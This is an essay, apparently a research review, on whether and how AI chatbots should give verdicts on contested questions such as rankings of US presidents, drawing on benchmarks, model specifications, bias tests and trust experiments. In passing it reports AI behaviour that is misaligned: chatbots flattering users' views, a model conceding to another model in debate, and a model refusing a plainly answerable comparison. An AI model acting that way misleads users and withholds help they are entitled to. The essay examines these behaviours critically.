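In physics, a model's answers have exposed errors in experts' solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, each with a definite answer that a world expert could typically find in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. It initially seemed to have missed several more, but when the organizers checked those with the physicists who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. Its one failure was on a problem whose solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

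The same thing has happened with older tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On three tests built largely from existing exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 apparent failures came from errors in the question, the answer key or the grading. In one case, the model had to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, with a fourth ball resting on top. It answered P/(3√6), but the grading program gave it no credit because the key listed the same quantity as √6P/18.

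Physicists could settle these cases by redoing the derivation and checking whether each step followed. Their own answer was only evidence of the right answer, so a good enough argument could overturn it. In TASTE, the researcher's preference counts as the right answer, so a model that disagreed with her would lose the point even if it had a better reason.

Even physics has questions of the second kind. Chandra and colleagues point out that a checkable calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking about it. Physicists share a sense of which problems are interesting, though they are far from unanimous, and the models didn't seem to have it. When asked for new problems, the models focused on details that a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues say this is an impression from experience that they can't quantify.

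Researchers can sometimes check a matter of taste by waiting for the results. *TasteVal* (2026) had at least two experts attempt each of its research tasks within fixed limits on time and computing power, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard for models to beat. Historians can't check whether Buchanan deserves his reputation this way, because they can't rerun the winter of 1860 with a different president.

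Users can still check much of a verdict on Buchanan, including what he told Congress about secession and which forts he reinforced. A model can therefore make its judgment more credible by separating those factual claims from the weight it gives each criterion. If it says, "I count lasting damage to the country above personal conduct, so I would name Buchanan," a user can look up the damage and argue with the ranking.

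### Several models, or one voice?

A user who doubts one chatbot's verdict can ask two others, but their agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

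Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula used earlier for scholars who share errors, three models with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a single model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of these copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

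*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that such figures depend heavily on what they are compared with. Two good students can both miss the hardest question on an exam without copying. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from which questions the models got wrong, so a blind spot shared by every model would have looked like a hard question. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when analyzed alone, but similar when the comparison included other companies' models.

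The dispute matters less to the user who asks three chatbots. She doesn't know which questions are hard for models, so the chatbots' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent opinions, whether the chatbots share a bias or just find the same questions hard.

All these questions had right answers, but models may differ more in their values. On the Reddit dilemmas, pairs of models chose the same initial verdict from five options in only 53% to 66% of cases. GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in about 80% of cases, while the other two models did so in little more than half. Models seem to agree more about presidents, since the chatbots Vasilyev tested rarely disagreed about whether an action had helped or harmed the country.

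Discussion then removes most of the differences. When models answered separately before debating, each pair ended up agreeing on 83% to 91% of the dilemmas. Someone who saw only the final verdicts would take them for two independent judgments, but in the debates between Claude and GPT-4.1, Claude made about nine-tenths of the changes. The models' explanations also came to cite more of the same values, which could reflect persuasion or imitation. It is therefore better to get a second model's opinion before showing it the first model's answer.

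### Should a model offer opinions at all?

One reason for a model to give its own judgment is candor. If training has biased a model for or against Trump, citing only surveys doesn't remove the bias. It may still affect which survey the model picks and which details it leaves out, where a user is less likely to notice it. If the model states its verdict openly, the user can discount it. The counterargument is that a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question has no settled opinion to disclose, so a confident "I think" would mislead the user about the model itself. In that case, candor requires the model to say that its answer is unstable.

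A model that gives its own judgment might also catch experts' errors, as Astra did. A skeptic can answer that a model in 1948 would have learned about Grant from the historians who were wrong about him, and that an original mistake looks just like an insight when nobody can check the verdict. These objections limit the argument, but a model can still notice that a historian's conclusion doesn't follow from her own evidence, or that two standard accounts contradict each other, and users can confirm either for themselves. It has much weaker grounds for correcting historians on how much equal justice should count.

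A user who has read the survey may still ask, "But what do you think?" Repeating the survey would not help her. The model could answer conditionally, giving a different name for each standard. That is often the better answer, but she may reasonably find it evasive if she wants a position to argue against.

The usual objection to models giving opinions is that a popular model reaches hundreds of millions of people who came for help with something else, and experiments suggest that models can be persuasive. A report of the 2024 survey also reaches these people and nudges them toward the scholars' view, so a model's reach is a reason for care with every kind of answer. The reason is stronger for opinions, because users can't check them against a document as they can a survey report.

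Another worry is that models repeating the same verdict everywhere could make people less inclined to argue against the majority, as with the chatbot of 1948. Competition between companies only partly addresses this, because their models make similar errors. A model can do more by stating the best objection to its own view, though users may remember only the verdict.

It is also hard to know where a model's values came from. The weight it gives to equal justice could come from historians, from the people who graded its sample answers, or from a company's instructions. A historian's values have mixed origins too, but readers can look up her earlier books and ask her to defend her values. Unclear origins are less of a problem for factual claims, because a user can assess the claim that Buchanan did little to stop secession without knowing how the model learned it. But the preferences of a company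 or a government could affect how much weight the model gives each value without users noticing, so a model that gives a verdict should at least state the weights it used.

### Easy cases

"Was slavery wrong?" is an evaluative question, and a model should answer yes. "Most ethicists today consider slavery wrong" would be accurate, but it would suggest that the question is open, just as saying that Biden won the 2020 election "according to election officials" would suggest that the result is in doubt. Setting out the slaveholders' arguments as one of two positions would be *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as evenly supported when the evidence or informed opinion strongly favors one. Refusing to answer would also mislead, because people usually decline to take sides only when more than one side is reasonable.

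The objections to giving opinions have little force when the question is whether slavery was wrong. It does no harm if a billion people hear that it was, and nobody needs to preserve disagreement about it. The origin of the model's values hardly matters either, because the reasons are plain: slavery treated people as property, held them by violence and broke up their families. The model should also keep its answer if a user objects that norms were different in 1800. That partly explains why slaveholders acted as they did, but the people they enslaved had not agreed to those norms. A model trained only on newspapers from the slave states in 1850 would have had to disagree with most of its sources to get the answer right.

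Somebody still has to decide which cases are easy, and people tend to find their own opinions obvious. It helps to check whether the verdict holds under every set of weights that informed people actually defend. The verdict that Buchanan was a failure comes close to passing, as his C-SPAN scores showed, and a model can give it in its own voice, with reasons. The claim that Trump was worse than Buchanan doesn't pass, so the worries about reach, uniformity and hidden values apply to it in full.

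Some questions combine an easy judgment with a contested one. For example, a model can say plainly that expelling the Cherokee from their land was wrong, while leaving open how much that should count against everything else Andrew Jackson did as president.

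## Setting out the disagreement

A model that leaves open how much Indian removal should count against Andrew Jackson still owes the user an answer about him. "Historians disagree" is true but not much help, because she can't tell what they disagree about or which side she would be on. A useful map of the disagreement takes five steps:

1. State the facts that all sides accept.
2. Name the standards they apply or weigh differently.
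3. Show which verdict follows from which standard.
4. Say who holds each position, and in what numbers.
5. Mark any factual claim in the dispute that is simply false.

The third step is the easiest to leave out. A user asking about Jackson can work out her own verdict if the model explains that the answer depends largely on how she weighs national unity against equal justice. A list of his achievements and wrongs alone brings her no closer to one.

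### Was Andrew Jackson a great president?

Jackson's admirers and critics agree on most of his record. In 1830 he signed the Indian Removal Act, and during his presidency the government drove the Choctaw, the Creek and other nations west of the Mississippi, and thousands of people died. Soldiers forced out the Cherokee in 1838, after he had left office, under a treaty his administration had made. When South Carolina declared federal tariffs void in 1832, he threatened to use force, Congress lowered the tariffs, and the state backed down. He vetoed a new charter for the national bank, withdrew the government's deposits from it and paid off the national debt. A financial panic began within weeks of his departure. He vetoed twelve bills, more than all earlier presidents combined, and he held people in slavery throughout.

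The disagreement begins when someone asks which of these facts matter most:

| If this counts most | The main evidence | Verdict on Jackson |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the Union together | He faced down South Carolina without a war | Great, or close to it |
| A strong president who answers to voters | The vetoes and the fight with the bank | Great |
| Limits on presidential power | The same vetoes and the same fight | Poor |
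| Equal justice | Indian removal and slavery | Among the worst |
| Economic management | The debt, the bank and the panic | Unclear |

The last row differs from the others because it involves an unanswered factual question. Economic historians still disagree about how far Jackson's bank policy caused the panic, so two people who both care most about the economy could reach different verdicts. A map should make clear to the user that better evidence could settle this part.

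Nobody has counted how many scholars hold each position, because surveys record the scores scholars give but not the standards they use. The model can still report survey results, such as Jackson's 21st place in 2024, how respondents split by party, and his much lower rank for equal justice in C-SPAN's survey. It can also name individual scholars, such as Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who admired Jackson.

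Jackson died sixteen years before the Civil War began, but Donald Trump said in 2017 that Jackson had been angry about what was happening with the war. Some defenders of removal say that the Cherokee agreed to leave, but a small group signed the treaty without authority, and the Cherokee government protested against it. There is no good contemporary source for Jackson's supposed reply to the Supreme Court, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it", which critics like to quote.

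Other claims are disputed but not plainly false. Andrew Jackson's biographer Robert Remini argued that Indian removal saved the southeastern nations from probable extinction. No one can check what would have happened without removal, so an account of the disagreement should attribute the claim to Remini and mention that other historians reject it.

Put together, the answer might read:

> It depends on what you want from a president. Jackson stopped South Carolina from defying federal law without starting a war, and he made the presidency much stronger. He also drove Native American nations off their land, which was wrong and killed thousands of people. Only a small group of Cherokee signed the treaty agreeing to leave, and their government rejected it. Jackson has a good claim to greatness if you care most about holding the Union together, but he was among the worst presidents if you care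 most about equal justice. Scholars surveyed in late 2023 ranked him 21st of 45, and the few Republicans among them rated him more highly than the Democrats did.

This answer takes a side on removal and on the treaty, and leaves open only how to weigh removal against the rest.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the vocabulary for such answers comes from Sorensen and colleagues (2024). In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, they distinguish three ways in which a model can be *pluralistic*, or open to more than one set of values:

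- An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers at once. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people consider acceptable in public debate.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a particular viewpoint on request, for example as an admirer of Jackson would.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some population gives it.

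Mapping is mostly Overton pluralism, with the population's numbers added in the fourth step.

Distributional pluralism is an odd goal for a model answering one person's question. Suppose that 40% of a population call Jackson great, 35% average and 25% a failure (these figures are invented). If qᵢ is the share of people who give answer i, and pᵢ is the share of the model's replies that give it, a simple measure of the mismatch is

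D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A model that always replied "great" would have a mismatch of 0.6. A model with a perfect score of 0 would tell 40 of every 100 users that Jackson was great and 25 that he was a failure, and none of them would learn that others got a different answer. Matching the distribution is useful for simulating a survey, but for a single user it is much better to describe the distribution.

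Sorensen and colleagues also presented evidence that standard alignment training may make models less distributionally pluralistic. If so, a model shouldn't use its own answers to estimate how opinion is divided. *Speak vs. Know* also supports this conclusion.

### Recognizing what is contested

A model has to recognize that informed people disagree before it can map their disagreement. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces X-Value, a test of a related skill. It consists of 4,750 questions and answers on public issues in 14 languages, and a model has to decide whether each answer expresses acceptable values.

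Native speakers first sorted each issue as *consensus*, where a shared legal, scientific or moral norm exists, or *pluralism*, where no single standard applies. They then judged each answer by the criteria for its category. Answers on consensus issues had to hold firm to the norm, make no excuses for wrongdoing and not mislead through selective facts. Answers on pluralism issues had to respect local laws and feelings, include every important viewpoint and avoid pushing one side. Four further checks, such as one for invented facts, applied to every answer, and an answer that failed any check failed overall.

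When ten leading models had only a definition of acceptable values, they matched the human verdicts 69% to 76% of the time. With the full checklist, they matched 74% to 83%. These scores are less impressive than they look because a program that failed every answer would score about 65%, the share that the accuracy figures imply people failed. With the checklist, GPT-5.2 moved closer to failing everything, rejecting 63% of the answers that people had accepted.

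Chen and colleagues also examined four models in the languages and subjects where they did worst. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to demand several perspectives on topics with a broad moral or legal consensus in the relevant culture. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus were too lenient and missed answers that endorsed a bad premise before correcting it. The test measures how models judge other people's answers, so a model that failed it might still map a disagreement well. But a model that can't tell settled questions from open ones will sometimes map the wrong questions.

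One problem with the labels is that an issue can count as consensus if people agree within a single region. By that rule, a defense of Indian removal might well have counted as consensus in Georgia in 1830, where state law and most white voters supported removal. Another problem is that the researchers replaced an answer when two annotators could not reconcile their judgments of it. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the cases where people disagree most.

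### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets different defaults for different kinds of question. On factual questions, the model should emphasize the positions with "the strongest scientific support". On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, though it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where several views deserve discussion, it should present the best arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

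Experts do not always accept the view that the evidence best supports, as happened with Ulysses Grant in 1948. A model following the rule would have had to decide how far W. E. B. Du Bois's evidence made up for his lack of support among leading historians, and whose acceptance counted, since Black readers and white historians saw Reconstruction differently.

OpenAI wants its models to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, and it counts selective emphasis and refusal to discuss a topic as ways of steering the user. These are defaults, so a company building on the model can instruct it to argue one side. When a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, one approved reply is to jokingly pretend to flip a coin. The joke raises a fair concern about forced choices, since an answer given only under pressure may not reflect any judgment.

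That version of the Spec dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised it again in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to the fifth step of a map. Neither revision's summary mentions a change to the passages on objectivity.

OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause, so a good overall score provides very little evidence of how a model handles disputes over presidents.

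Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Claude should present multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should also generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. Part of the reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could make opinion more uniform.

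The constitution is bolder about expert opinion. It says Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even when this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies", and that Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Askell and colleagues call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treat them as a form of dishonesty.

OpenAI decides how much space to give a view partly by how widely it is accepted. Anthropic treats a lack of consensus as a reason to present several views, but lets Claude dispute a consensus where one exists. On Jackson, both approaches lead a model to lay out the competing views, but they might have differed over Grant in 1948. A model following OpenAI's rule would probably have given Du Bois a short paragraph, while one following Anthropic's could have argued that he was right, if it could recognize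 that he was.

Neither approach makes clear what a model should do when a user asks directly for its opinion of Jackson. The constitution seems to permit an answer, since the opinion would no longer be unsolicited. But since early 2024 Anthropic has trained models to be reluctant to express personal opinions at all on controversial political and social topics. It is debatable whether Jackson, who died in 1845, is such a topic, though the gap between Republican and Democratic scholars suggests that he might be.

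### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

*Even-handedness* means treating opposed political positions with equal depth, quality and willingness to engage. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for this with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair approach the same topic from opposite political sides. For example, one might ask for an argument in favor of Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an argument in favor of the Republican alternative. Other pairs ask for stories, jokes or an assessment of the evidence.

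Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria. To score well on even-handedness, both answers in a pair had to be similarly deep, engaged and well supported, so three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two criteria were whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
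|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Newer Claude models score about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

A score of 95% means that 95% of the pairs passed, not that the model's answers are 95% balanced. The grader gives each pair a probability of being even-handed, and Anthropic counts every pair above 0.5 as a pass, so a pair that barely passes counts as much as a perfect one. The comparison between companies is also rough, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which include directions on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any such instructions.

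Since a Claude model was grading other Claude models, Anthropic tried other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, while human graders had agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Agreement between models is only weak evidence that the grades are right, because models often make the same mistakes. The cases where the graders differed are more informative. In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic attributes the largest gap, over Llama 4, to pairs in which one answer only observed that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs, while Claude failed them.

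The test measures steerable pluralism more than the ability to set out a disagreement. Opus 4.1 passed on 95% of pairs, but only 46% of its responses acknowledged an opposing view. It often wrote a good one-sided case for whoever asked, which is fine if the user wanted a debate speech but doesn't show the range of views.

A model can also pass the paired test while leaning to one side. It might write equally strong essays for and against Jackson but condemn him every time someone makes it choose. The chatbots in Vasilyev's study scored Democratic administrations well above Republican ones, yet they might have passed the paired test. A model with no consistent preference could also write better essays for one side because its training data contains more of that side's arguments. A developer who wants to rule out both problems needs to compare the paired essays and check which side the model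 picks when made to choose.

The test also doesn't measure accuracy. It rewards a model for offering similarly strong evidence for both sides, but sometimes one side's evidence is much weaker. A model asked to argue that fraud decided the 2020 election, and then that it didn't, should offer far stronger evidence the second time.

### False balance

The main argument against mapping is that it can make a lopsided question look evenly divided. Critics have long accused journalists of doing this with climate change by pairing a scientist with a skeptic. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether the practice misleads people.

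Participants learned how many members of an expert panel stood on each side of various issues. Nearly all the experts agreed on some issues, and they were divided on others. One group saw only the counts, while another also saw comments from two experts, one on each side. The people who read the comments distinguished less clearly between the issues with strong agreement and those without. They also perceived less agreement overall, and were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the near-unanimous issues to guide government policy.

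Reporting the numbers may not be enough to show readers how experts are divided. Koehler's participants saw the complete count, but two quotations still blurred their sense of it. Suppose 40 scholars out of 42 take one side. A model that quotes one scholar from each side gives half its quotations to about a twentieth of the panel, and adding "40 to 2" may not correct the impression of a more even split.

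The better remedy is for a model to answer lopsided questions directly, such as whether James Buchanan was a failure, and mention at most that a few people disagree. It can then save mapping for questions like the one about Jackson, where quoting an admirer and a critic gives a roughly accurate picture. Even for these questions, a model can create a false balance within part of the answer. If it gave a defender of Indian removal as much room as the policy's critics, it would be treating the easy part of the question as open. The facts, and any equally secure moral judgments, should therefore come before the list of competing standards.

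A model that gives each view space in proportion to its support must also decide whose opinions to count. Nearly all presidential scholars rate Trump very low, so a summary proportioned to their views would give his defenders a sentence or two. Yet just under half of American voters chose him in 2024. Votes aren't ratings of presidents, and they aren't evidence about what he did in office. But scholars have less authority over how much the economy should count against constitutional norms, and it would be misleading to suggest that hardly anyone disagrees with them on that question. A model can follow expert opinion when deciding how much space to give each view of a president's record, and look to the wider public for the range of views on how much each consideration should count.

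### Too long, too evasive, too narrow

The answer on Jackson above runs to well over a hundred words, and few people want that much in reply to a casual question. Most of it can wait:

> Strong on holding the Union together, terrible on equal justice. Scholars rank him near the middle overall.

This leaves out the history but keeps the two standards most likely to change the verdict. Someone who has already made clear what she cares about needs even less detail. If she asks how Jackson ranks on equal justice, the model can just answer "near the bottom."

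A map of the disagreement can also be a way of avoiding an answer, and one made of "some argue" and "others believe" is fairly called cowardly. The answer on Jackson is different because a user could show that its claims are mistaken. It states what happened in South Carolina, that removal was wrong, and that putting equal justice first leads to a low rating. It leaves out only the model's own weighting. A user can ask for that too, but she is then asking for the model's own judgment. How users in general react to neutral answers is a separate, empirical question.

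A harder complaint to answer is that whoever sets the range of views controls the result. Overton pluralism covers "reasonable" answers and OpenAI asks for "significant" views, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable and which views are significant. In one exercise, OpenAI asked people to rank four answers to each prompt, then had a model rank the same answers by the Model Spec. OpenAI concedes that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so the model's ranking depends partly on which model interprets it. Governments have also begun to write neutrality rules for AI.

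Reporting a survey doesn't avoid the problem, since someone chose the panel. A developer can adopt a rule that users can inspect. Such a rule might include a standard if informed people defend it and applying it would change the verdict. In Jackson's case, respect for limits on presidential power qualifies, but courage in duels doesn't, because hardly anyone defends it as a test of a president. A standard doesn't need majority support under this rule, so the rule could have kept Du Bois's view in a summary of opinion about Grant in 1948. But someone must still judge who is informed, and many of the historians who dismissed Du Bois would have said that he wasn't.

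## How each way of answering affects trust

A developer can publish its rule for choosing which views to include, but few users will read it. Most will judge the model by the answers they get, and they may trust a bad answer or dismiss a good one. For example, a model that tells every user their favorite president was great will probably be popular, and users may stop using one that accurately reports scholars' low opinion of him.

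### Trust and warranted trust

*Trust* is a user's willingness to accept what a model tells her. It is *warranted trust* when it is based on the model's reliability on that kind of question. If a model misstates one survey in five, a user trusts it too much if she believes every report and too little if she rejects them all because she dislikes professors.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to use what the model says. People can rely heavily on a system that doesn't deserve it. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users tend to trust answers that contain references, even when the sources are irrelevant or invented, but their trust typically falls once they look the references up.

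A user can check a report or a map against its sources, but can't confirm a contested verdict that way. Most experiments measure only trust or something similar, such as approval, because measuring whether trust is warranted requires an independent standard for a good answer.

### Reporting what experts agree on

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments on what happens when people are told that scientists agree about climate change, genetically modified food or vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, and their own belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message perceived more agreement than about 71% of those who hadn't seen it, but believed the claim more strongly than only about 55% of them.

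These experiments measure whether people accept a report and whether they adopt the experts' view, not whether they trust whoever delivers the message. Since scientists do agree about these facts, both changes make people more accurate.

Messages about expert consensus also work on people who distrust the experts. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message corrected misperceptions more among people with low trust in climate scientists and among those on the political right. These groups had underestimated the consensus by more, so they had more to learn. The researchers had expected a larger effect among people who trusted climate scientists. The participants were volunteers recruited online,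 and two-thirds had degrees, so the result may not hold for everyone.

Accepting the report doesn't always lead people to support a policy. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that a message about vaccination raised perceived consensus by around ten percentage points, but found no causal evidence that perceiving a consensus increases support for vaccination. On climate change, Većkalov and colleagues found no direct effect on support for public action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which pools nine studies, however, found an increase in support through changes in belief and worry.

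The gap between 0.55 and 0.12 is encouraging for contested judgments. The purpose of reporting the 2024 survey is to tell users what the scholars think, and users don't need to agree. The experiments suggest that people can learn what experts think without changing their own views much.

But all of this evidence is about scientific facts, and people may respond differently to presidential rankings. Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, whereas Trump's supporters may already expect professors to rank him last. If so, telling them about the ranking wouldn't correct a mistaken belief about what experts think. They can also easily attribute the ranking to the panel's politics.

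That explanation can be perfectly rational. Suppose an admirer of Trump thinks it equally likely that the scholars are fair or hostile to him. She believes a fair panel would have a 10% chance of putting him last, and a hostile panel an 80% chance. Once she hears that he came last, the probability that the panel is fair should fall to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

A critic of Trump may think that fair and hostile panels were equally likely to rank Trump last, so after seeing the ranking he still puts the probability that the panel was fair at 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one accurate report can destroy the scholars' credibility with one user and add nothing to it with another. We don't know whether the user who lost trust in the scholars would also blame the model for passing the report on.

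### Arguing for the experts' view

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4.1 argue for what most academic economists think, rather than just report it. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a view that those economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth. ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation while staying truthful. Among participants who weren't warned beforehand, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

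Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by only 0.86 points, 28% less than without this information. The share of people who completely abandoned the view dropped from 34% to 22%. Participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

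The experiment mainly measures persuasion, but general trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly after the strong warning. This loss can't have been warranted for everyone, because Democrats and Republicans received opposite warnings about the same model with the same instructions, and its training data can't lean both ways. Politicians give similar warnings, as Missouri's attorney general did in 2025 after chatbots ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism.

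People may still be easy to sway on whether ChatGPT is politically biased. In the group that saw no warning, surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026, most had no strong opinion, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. Such opinions will matter more as people bring more political questions to chatbots. In the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall cites a survey estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics.

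### What *Nature* lost by endorsing Biden

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, criticizing Trump's handling of the pandemic. This is a useful comparison for a model giving its own judgment, because a source that people consult for facts took a side on a contested question. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Everyone then answered questions about *Nature*, the two candidates and scientists in general.

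Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, trust in its knowledge rose by 0.11 and trust in its impartiality hardly changed. At those rates, the journal would need about eight Biden supporters in its audience for every Trump supporter to keep average trust in its knowledge unchanged. Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists generally, though much less. The endorsement barely changed opinions of the candidates.

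Zhang measured behavior as well as stated trust. Participants could request articles from *Nature* and other sources about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't read about the endorsement requested *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had.

Readers could reasonably trust the journal's political impartiality less after the endorsement. But the endorsement is much weaker evidence of whether its article on vaccines was accurate, so readers who avoided that article may have missed good information.

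However, a source that has lost trust by taking sides may still be believed when it reports a consensus, provided that people keep reading it. Participants also read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree about human-caused climate change. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were not significantly less likely than other Trump supporters to believe that scientists agree.

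Like *Nature*, a chatbot could lose trust on science by giving a political opinion. A user who finds its verdict on Trump unfair could take her later questions about vaccines elsewhere too. But *Nature* volunteered its opinion, while chatbot users often ask for one. Zhang found that trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. By analogy, an opinion that a user requests should reduce trust in a model less than one the model adds to an answer about something else.

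The effect on trust probably also depends on the subject. *Nature* was telling people how to vote, and Zhang contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility. A model that calls Trump the worst president while he is in office comes close to making a political endorsement. Calling Buchanan the worst would offend almost no one on partisan grounds, so it would presumably reduce trust very little.

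### Chatbots with opinions

Experiments on opinionated chatbots fit the pattern so far, though they are smaller or less direct. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), about 80 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or stayed balanced. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Some participants found the opposing chatbot pushy, but one thought it unreliable because it switched to the participant's opinion after a single challenge.

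A chatbot can lose people's trust without having done badly. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots presented themselves as belonging to a political side and sometimes took a stance their side wouldn't usually take. When they did, the conversations reduced polarization but left people trusting AI less than when a chatbot from their own side agreed with them.

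A chatbot can also influence a user who doesn't share its politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political decisions with a chatbot before making them. GeekWire reports that some of the chatbots had instructions to answer as a radical Democrat or a radical Republican. Democrats gave more money to public safety after talking to conservative versions, and Republicans gave more to education after talking to liberal ones. By contrast, *Nature*'s endorsement had changed hardly anyone's mind about the candidates. The difference might be that a chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up, though a budget allocation is also easier to reconsider than a presidential vote.

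### Do people want balance?

The political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer worked with Hall on the largest study of how slanted Americans think AI models are. It collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Participants compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and judged which way each answer leaned. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Democrats saw this lean too, though less strongly than Republicans.

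The researchers then told the models to be neutral. The new answers used more words like "complex" and "balance" and gave both sides more space. People, especially Republicans, saw less slant in these answers. People also rated them as better and, according to Harrison, were more likely to trust them.

These findings are about trust and don't show whether it was warranted. Hall himself calls neutrality "not a panacea", and recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Perceived slant is still worth measuring separately from the even-handedness scores that developers publish, because those scores come from AI graders, which Hall's group found often disagree with people about what is slanted.

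Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, come closer to testing a map of the disagreement. They chose 20 disputes about values, avoiding purely factual ones, and wrote a balanced answer of at most 150 words to each, with a short opening, one paragraph for each side and a closing on the trade-offs. 7,434 Americans rated these answers, one-sided answers and the models' ordinary answers. The table gives average approval, from 0 to 1.

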